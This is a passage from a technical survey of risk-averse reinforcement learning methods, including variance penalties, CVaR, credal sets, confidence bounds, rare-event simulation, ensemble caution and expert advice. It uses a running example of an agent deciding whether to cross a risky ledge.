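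Szlak and Shamir object to variance penalties because good luck also raises the variance, as the first section showed. They also mention an odd result from earlier work, in which an agent that has had unusually high rewards early in an episode may seek low rewards afterwards to bring its total back towards the average. Their method avoids part of the problem because it replays bad outcomes. If half of the updates come from replay, the earlier action that returns 5 or, rarely, 55 has an apparent value of 6.25, which still beats the safe action's 6, while the ledge's apparent value drops to −16.25.

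Some safety experiments test whether an agent avoids variance rather than hazards. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) uses a grid of four rooms with a patch of "unsafe" ice. Rewards on the ice are spread evenly from −15 to 15, so they average 0, the same as on normal squares. The agent penalises the squared TD error, and it learned to walk around the ice, which made its returns less variable. But the ice is as likely to help the agent as to hurt it, and its variance is easy to learn because large deviations are common. By the formula for kurtosis, about 80 visits are enough to estimate that variance with a 10% error, compared with 1,700 for the ledge.

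The same team tested the penalty on three Atari games. A small weight improved the average score in each, from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man, for example. A larger weight could sharply reduce the score, as in Q\*bert, where it fell from 16,881 without a penalty to 298 with a weight of 0.25. Jain and colleagues point out that the variable rewards in Ms. Pac-Man come from the diamonds in the corners, which a player wants to collect. In games like this, a strong penalty on variance can lead the agent to avoid the rewards it needs to score well.

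### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids these problems by ignoring the good outcomes. At a level τ, it is the average of the worst share τ of all outcomes. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. The actions from the examples compare as follows:

| Action | Mean | Score with a penalty of half a standard deviation | CVaR at 5% |
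|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action: always 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ledge: 10, or −40 with probability 0.05 | 7.5 | 2.05 | −40 |
| Windfall: 5, or 55 with probability 0.05 | 7.5 | 2.05 | 5 |
| Always −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| −40, or 10 with probability 0.1 | −35 | −42.5 | −40 |

CVaR distinguishes the windfall from the ledge, and it never ranks an action below one that can only turn out worse or equal. In the last two rows it gives a tie, which the mean can break. On the ledge, the agent prefers the safe action for any τ below 0.625.

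A drawback of CVaR is that estimating it leaves most of the data unused. To estimate CVaR at level τ, the agent averages the worst τn of its n outcomes, with τn rounded up. At a level of 5%, it uses only five of 100 outcomes. For normally distributed outcomes, a standard approximation implies that estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 6 times as many visits at a level of 5%, 21 times as many at 1%, and 144 times as many at 0.1%.

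CVaR is no better than variance at detecting a hazard the agent hasn't yet experienced. After ten safe crossings of the ledge, an agent estimates the CVaR as 10. CVaR has an advantage only once the agent has fallen. If one of the ten crossings ends in a fall, the estimated CVaR at 5% is −40, which is exactly right, whereas the estimated variance is 250, more than twice the true variance.

The right level also depends on how often the hazard occurs, which the designer may not know. If falls happen once in 1,000 crossings, the worst 5% of outcomes include one fall for every 49 safe crossings and average 9, so an agent using this level would cross even with perfect knowledge. To keep it off the ledge, τ has to be below 1.25%, which requires even more data.

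Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, try to get around the shortage by learning about extreme losses from moderate ones. They fit a standard family of curves to all losses above a threshold u, then extrapolate. In the simplest case, where the excess over the threshold is exponentially distributed with mean σ,

CVaR = u + σ(1 + ln(share of losses above u / τ))

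Suppose that 10% of losses exceed u, by 5 on average. The CVaR at 1% is then u + 5 × (1 + ln 10), or about u + 16.5. With 1,000 outcomes, this estimate uses the 100 largest losses, while the ordinary estimate uses the 10 largest.

One test of the method used hedging, in which a trader buys and sells assets to offset possible losses on a contract. Under normal conditions, the agents behaved much like agents with the ordinary CVaR estimate. In extreme market scenarios, they lost less than those agents at every training sample size in the study. The method suits market losses because they come in all sizes, so moderate losses give information about extreme ones. By contrast, safe crossings of the ledge give no information about falls, and if all falls carry the same penalty, the formula for the shape of the curve divides by zero.

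### Allowing for missing data

An agent that uses CVaR usually treats its best estimate of the probabilities as the truth. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, warn that such methods may fail where the agent knows least. With their method, the agent considers a set of probabilities that fit the data reasonably well and prepares for the worst of them. The set is large when there are few similar observations and shrinks as they accumulate.

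In the ledge example, suppose an agent considers every fall probability that makes its record at least 5% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After n safe crossings, it considers all probabilities up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten crossings. In the worst of these cases, the CVaR at 5% is −40, so the agent takes the safe option, worth 6, whereas an agent that trusts its best estimate would cross.

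Both agents use the same measure of risk, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat missing data. The cautious agent would cross the ledge only if its data included about 750 safe crossings and no falls. It wouldn't make those crossings itself, so the data would have to come from elsewhere.

An agent could also get a perfect safety record by refusing everything unfamiliar, so the performance it loses through caution matters as much as the record. Löhr and colleagues report that, in experiments that included reinforcement learning, their method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and sacrificed little expected performance. But the method works from a fixed list of possible outcomes, so it can prepare for a crash only if the designer has listed one.

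### When the reward leaves out the harm

CVaR and variance both describe the agent's returns, so they can only protect against harm that the rewards reflect. A simulation of computer network defence in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) illustrates this limit. The paper counts an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, which corresponds to attackers compromising many machines at once. Agents trained with CVaR had catastrophic episodes 9% of the time, compared with 1.5% (three of 200) and 1% (one of 100) for two systems without it. The two lower rates are imprecise because they rest on so few catastrophic episodes, but there is no sign that CVaR helped.

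Better returns in the worst episodes didn't mean fewer catastrophes either. Among the systems without a safety constraint, the one with the best average return over its worst 10% of episodes, −5,864, had catastrophes in 3.5% of them. A system with a limit on its operating costs had none, although its worst 10% averaged lower, at −9,694.

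## What should an agent do about an action it has tried too few times?

An agent that has crossed the ledge ten times can't reliably estimate the variance of its return, but it still has to choose an action. It can assume the highest probability of falling that is consistent with its record, or look for more information from similar actions, a simulator or an expert. Each of these options depends on knowledge that ten crossings can't provide, such as how bad a fall would be or which other ledges are similar.

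### Acting on an upper bound

The upper limit on the fall probability p from the previous section, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n safe crossings, is also a 95% confidence limit, because any higher p would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For large n, it is close to 3/n. An agent can judge the ledge by its lowest plausible value, 10 − 50p at the limit, instead of by its average of 10:

| Safe crossings | Highest plausible fall probability | Lowest plausible value | Chance of this record if p is 5% |
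|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | −2.9 | 60% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 6.0 | 16% |
| 181 | 1.6% | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.95 | practically 0 |

After ten crossings, the agent takes the safe reward of 6. It needs 36 crossings without a fall to show that the ledge is better on average, or 181 if it also subtracts half the standard deviation calculated from the highest plausible fall probability. It needs about 3,000 to show that the fall probability is below 0.1%.

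For a record without falls, this is much tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound from the section on independent outcomes. The Bernstein bound gave a lowest value of −37.8 after ten crossings and takes 109 crossings to reach 6.

The limit covers only how often a fall happens. The agent also has to know how bad a fall would be, which it can't learn from a record without falls. If a designer wrongly assumes that the worst possible reward is 0, the lowest plausible value after ten crossings is 7.4, and the agent crosses.

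A 95% limit also fails 5% of the time, which matters when an agent tests many actions. Out of 1,000 ledges that each give way in 8% of crossings, about 50 will hold for all 36 test crossings. And the limit only applies while conditions stay the same, so safe crossings in summer don't show that a ledge is safe in snow.

Each test crossing also exposes the agent to the hazard. On the original ledge, it has an 84% chance of falling at least once in 36 crossings. Even if the true fall probability is only 0.01%, an agent trying to show that it is below 0.1% has a 26% chance of a fall in the 3,000 crossings. After one fall, it needs about 4,700 crossings in total.

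### Marking a pair as "known"

A simpler rule sets a minimum number of visits in advance. In *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) analyze an agent that marks a state-action pair as known when its visit count reaches a threshold, and replans only then. The agent adds a bonus to the reward of unfamiliar pairs, so it tends to seek them out. They prove that this agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

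The threshold depends on what the agent assumes about the world. If it has separate beliefs about where each pair leads and knows the rewards, the threshold is

γ²S² / (ρε²(1 − γ)²)

where S is the number of states, ε is the largest bonus that a known pair may still have, and ρ is a small allowed probability of error. Their theorem requires very small values of ε and ρ. Take a world with five states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and 10. To guarantee with a probability of 80% that the agent's policy comes within 4 of the best value, the formula gives about 1.3 trillion visits to each pair. But if the agent believes that every action always has the same result, one visit is enough, and it would mark the ledge as known after a single safe crossing.

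In practice, a designer has to pick a much smaller threshold than the theorem's. With a threshold of 36, an optimistic agent keeps crossing the ledge until the count reaches 36, and will probably fall before then. A cautious designer could instead forbid the action until the count reaches 36, but then the agent can't raise the count itself.

The threshold also doesn't depend on what happened during the visits. If a hazard strikes once in 1,000 crossings, 96% of agents will reach a count of 36 without seeing it and will then treat the ledge as known.

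### Penalties for small counts

An agent can adjust each value by an amount that shrinks gradually with visits, instead of using a sharp threshold. Sorg and colleagues compare two such bonuses from earlier work, β/n and β/√n, where n is the number of visits and β is a constant the designer chooses. Subtracting the bonus instead of adding it turns it into a penalty, so the agent avoids unfamiliar actions.

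This is useful when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't correct an overrated action by trying it. For example, suppose a dataset contains 20 bad ledges, each with a 20% fall probability and three recorded crossings. Crossing any of them has a true value of 0, but about ten have no recorded fall and appear to be worth 10. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of these over a safe action with thousands of visits.

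*The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* subtracts a penalty of this kind from the estimated values of rarely visited state-action pairs. Its guarantees can then hold even if the data cover only some of the pairs.

For outcomes between −40 and 10, a standard 95% bound gives a penalty of 61.2/√n after n visits. A bad ledge with three safe crossings then scores −25. The original ledge becomes acceptable sooner when the dataset contains fewer uses of the safe action, because the agent is then also unsure of that action. The ledge needs 177 safe crossings to score higher than a safe action used 10,000 times, but only 37 if the safe action was used 100 times.

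The penalty is reliable only if the dataset is a fair sample of what happened. If a fall destroys the recorder along with the agent, 1,000 attempts at the original ledge leave about 950 records, all of safe attempts, and the penalty is small.

### Borrowing from similar actions

A Bayesian agent can start with an estimate based on similar actions and adjust it as it gains experience. Suppose that other ledges have averaged one fall in 20 crossings, and the agent gives this prior experience the weight of 20 crossings. After n crossings of a new ledge with k falls, it estimates the fall probability as

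(1 + k) / (20 + n)

After ten safe crossings, the estimated chance of a fall is 3.3% instead of 0. The ledge then has a value of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 9.0. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, it scores 3.8, so the agent takes the safe action. Without the prior, the ledge scored 10. Borrowed data can therefore produce a useful risk penalty before the agent's first fall on the new ledge.

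Sorg and colleagues measured the benefit of pooling in a chain of five states, where an action slips and has the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. One agent kept separate beliefs about each state-action pair. Another treated the slip probability as the same everywhere, so it updated its beliefs about all the pairs after each step. Over the first 1,000 steps, the pooling agent collected 3,645 in reward and the agent with separate beliefs collected 3,465, while the best possible policy averages 3,677. Pooling removed most of the loss, but the pooling agent's assumption of a single slip probability was correct in this chain.

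When the pairs differ, pooling can hide a local hazard. Suppose ordinary ledges give way once in 1,000 crossings, and the agent gives this experience the weight of 1,000 crossings. It then tries a cracked ledge that gives way in one crossing out of five, and falls twice in its first ten crossings. Those ten crossings alone give an average return of 0, which is correct. With the prior from ordinary ledges included, the agent estimates a fall probability of 3/1,010, or 0.3%, and gives the cracked ledge a score of 8.5. If it keeps falling once in five crossings, it abandons the ledge only after about 85 crossings and 17 falls.

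If the prior had the weight of only ten crossings, the two falls would raise the estimate to 10%, and the agent would leave. The right weight depends on how much ledges differ. An agent can estimate this from experience with many ledges. But if only one ledge in 1,000 is cracked, an agent that has crossed 50 sound ones will conclude that all ledges are alike.

### Rare events in a simulator

A simulator can produce hazards more often than they occur in reality. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raise the probability of a rare event from its true value p to some higher value q. The agent then corrects for this by weighting each outcome:

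weight = p/q after a rare event, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise

The weighted average has the same expected value as an average of ordinary outcomes.

For example, suppose a fall from a ledge occurs once in 1,000 crossings and gives a reward of −10,000, while a safe crossing gives 10. The true value of crossing is −0.01, far below the safe action's 6. Without the simulator changing how often falls occur, 37% of agents cross 1,000 times without a fall and estimate the value as 10. If the simulator makes half of the crossings end in a fall, each fall gets a weight of 0.002 and contributes −20, while each safe crossing contributes 19.98. The average of 100 such crossings has a standard error of 2, which is small enough for the agent to reject the ledge.

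The same weights also help estimate the variance of the return. In this example, estimating it with an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated crossings, compared with 99,700 ordinary ones.

Oversampling can also make the estimated value less precise. If a fall gives −40 instead of −10,000, falls have little effect on the average, so sampling them half of the time works worse than ordinary sampling. Frank and colleagues therefore adjust q during learning, so that the share of rare events matches their share in the value of the state.

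One test of the method used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. The network had no spare routes, so a single broken link left traffic undelivered and incurred a large penalty. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days, and the algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while ordinary TD estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same result. The method also beat ordinary TD learning in a smaller test on random problems, although the TD agent used 2,300 times as much simulated experience per step.

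The method needs a list of the rare-event states and the true probability of reaching them. It also assumes that these events occur independently of the agent's actions, as a gust of wind does. An error in the assumed probability biases the estimated values. If falls happen once in 1,000 crossings but the designer believes they happen once in 10,000, the ledge's estimated value is 9 instead of −0.01. More simulation can't reveal the mistake, because the designer sets the rate of falls in the simulator. Frank and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the true probability from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

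A later method, *OFFER*, doesn't need a list of the important events in advance. It learns which conditions to simulate more often by reducing the noise in its policy updates, and can discover significant rare events this way. But it can only find events that the simulator can produce.

### Preparing for the worst of several models

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (preprint 2021, journal article 2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues try to make an agent cautious without telling it which actions are safe. They train many neural networks on the same familiar data to predict rewards. The algorithm then repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy against the k that give it the lowest return. With k = N, it optimises the policy for the average prediction, and with k = 1 and N = 20, for the worst of 20.

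On the ledge, an agent could draw possible fall probabilities in the same way. If it considers all probabilities equally likely at first and then crosses safely 20 times, its average estimate of the fall probability is 4.5%. Crossing then has a value of 7.7, so an agent that uses the average crosses. The cautious agent uses the highest of 20 draws from its beliefs, which averages 15.6% and gives crossing a value of 2.2, so it does not cross.

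In the first experiment, the agent saw images of handwritten digits and received 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise. It could also ask for help, which always gave 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent saw pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had no reward data. A policy based on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The most cautious policy, which prepared for each image separately, asked on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. The letters it didn't ask about usually resembled digits, as o resembles 0. It asked about only 2% of new digits, so its caution lost little reward on the kind of image it was trained on.

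A single policy that had to prepare for all the images at once asked for help less often, on at most 29% of the clothing images and 6% of the letters. The worst network was the worst on average over the whole collection, so it could still be optimistic about any particular image.

When the networks were trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, planning for the networks that predicted the lowest rewards no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks hadn't learned that help always gives about the same reward, so they disagreed about the safe action too. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was even stronger than with all of them. An agent that uses disagreement to avoid a rarely tried action therefore needs enough experience with the safe alternative.

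Mohammedalamen and colleagues also trained an agent to drive in a small grid where obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, less cautious policies almost always drove at full speed. The cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks predicted from the collisions in the ditches that collisions on the road would also be bad. If the training data had contained no collisions, the networks might all have failed to predict this.

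The method covers only uncertainty about rewards and assumes the agent knows where its actions lead. It also needs a table of states and has to evaluate the policy exactly under every sampled network, and the experiments used up to 2,000 networks. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling extend cautious learning to problems where the agent sometimes can't observe its reward. They use it to reduce overgeneralization, in which an agent relies too much on what it learned elsewhere.

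### Asking for help

An agent that recognises its own uncertainty can hand the decision to someone else. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. Its network has several output heads, each of which learns the quantiles of the return from different parts of the data. The agent computes two measures:

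- For epistemic uncertainty, it takes the variance between the heads' estimates of CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, and averages this over all actions.
- For aleatoric uncertainty, it averages the heads' predictions and takes the variance of the lowest quantiles for the action it intends to take.

If either measure exceeds a set percentile of its own recent values, the agent asks an expert. In the best version, it then follows the expert for five steps and can't ask again for the next five. A budget limits the share of training in which the agent may receive advice. The researchers tested the trained agents on junctions they had never seen, without the expert:

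| Advice budget | Success rate, 75% traffic | Success rate, full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The agent did worse with a 75% advice budget than with no advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the expert. Letting the agent stop following the expert early, once its own action seemed better, raised the success rate in 75% traffic from 0.64 to 0.72. Giving advice for only one step at a time brought no clear benefit, even with a 50% budget.

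These differences are uncertain because each version had only three training runs, and the success rates varied by about 0.05 between runs and tests. The expert could also read the positions and speeds of all vehicles directly from the simulator, which a human adviser couldn't do. The tests took place after training, so they don't measure how many crashes the advice prevented while the agent was learning.

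A percentile threshold adapts to the scale of the uncertainty, but it only identifies situations that are more uncertain than other recent ones. An agent that spends a long time in unfamiliar traffic will eventually treat that level of uncertainty as normal and ask less often. Averaging the uncertainty over actions can also hide an untried action. If the variance across heads is 1 for each of nine familiar actions and 100 for an untried one, the average is only 10.9.

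Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no expert after training. The car braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric measure exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on a set of validation drives. In 75% traffic, this raised the success rate slightly, to 0.76. Stopping is a reasonable default for a car waiting at a junction but could be dangerous on a motorway, so the designer still has to know which action is safe.

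*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) also lets the agent abstain. The agent chooses a region of inputs that it trusts and commits to acting only where its evidence doesn't already establish harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average loss from not knowing the best choices in advance goes to 0 if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This assumption would fail if the distribution changed, for example when a road gets its first snow.

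### The cost of optimism and pessimism

An optimistic agent tries unfamiliar actions and gathers data, but it accepts some harm along the way. A pessimistic agent avoids that harm, but it may never learn that an action it avoids is good. Which mistake is worse depends on how long the agent will use what it learns and how much harm a bad action can do.

Suppose some ledges are sound and never give way, while the others give way in 20% of crossings. The agent can't tell them apart, but it can try one and stop after the first fall. On a sound ledge, it gains 4 per decision compared with the safe action. On a bad one, if a fall gives −40, it makes five crossings on average and loses a total of 30. Trying the ledge pays off on average if the share of sound ledges is above these levels:

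| Decisions ahead | Reward for a fall | Share of sound ledges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −40 | 0.7% |
| 10 | −40 | 40% |
| 1,000 | −10,000 | 71% |

In the first case, an agent that insists on proof before its first crossing gives up 4,000 on every sound ledge to avoid an average loss of 30 on a bad one. This leaves it worse off on average unless nearly all ledges are bad. In the last case, insisting on proof is sensible unless most ledges are sound. The agent's visit count is 0 in all three cases, so the count alone can't determine how cautious it should be.

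Caution may also give very little protection. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) inferred the rewards in 100 random gridworlds from a few short expert demonstrations. It then compared a policy chosen for the average of the plausible rewards with a cautious policy chosen for the worst 10% of them, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best policy for the true rewards. With a fast approximate method, the cautious policy's average return over the plausible rewards was 89.6, compared with 106.4 for the other policy. In the worst 10% of cases, it returned 49.7 compared with 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. With a slower and more exact method, caution lowered the average return by only 4.4 and raised the return in the worst cases by 2.2. When an agent's beliefs are inaccurate, caution may therefore lower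 its average return without protecting it from the worst cases.

Some exploration can be worthwhile even if a mistake is fatal. Sorg and colleagues tested this in Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a dark cave of 16 squares with a monster and deep pits. The agent has one life and one arrow. It smells the monster from a neighbouring square and feels a breeze next to a pit, and it gets 1 for killing the monster, minus 0.01 for each other step. All the agents had the same correct prior and updated it properly, but they treated their remaining uncertainty differently:

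| Rule | Average reward per game |
|---|---|
| Bonus for uncertainty under the agent's beliefs | 0.508 |
| Bonus of β/n | 0.293 |
| Bonus of β/√n | 0.291 |
| No bonus | 0.266 |
| Plan as if the most favourable of 20 sampled caves were real | 0.183 |

The most optimistic agent turned and shot on its first move because the monster was straight ahead in one of its imagined caves. Count-based bonuses helped little, and a large β/√n bonus made the agent spend most of its time on harmless actions that taught it nothing, such as turning in circles. The best agent looked for moves that would reduce its uncertainty about the cave, and could use a breeze in one square to judge the squares around it. It took calculated risks to get this information, since it knew from the start that each square had a 20% chance of containing a pit.
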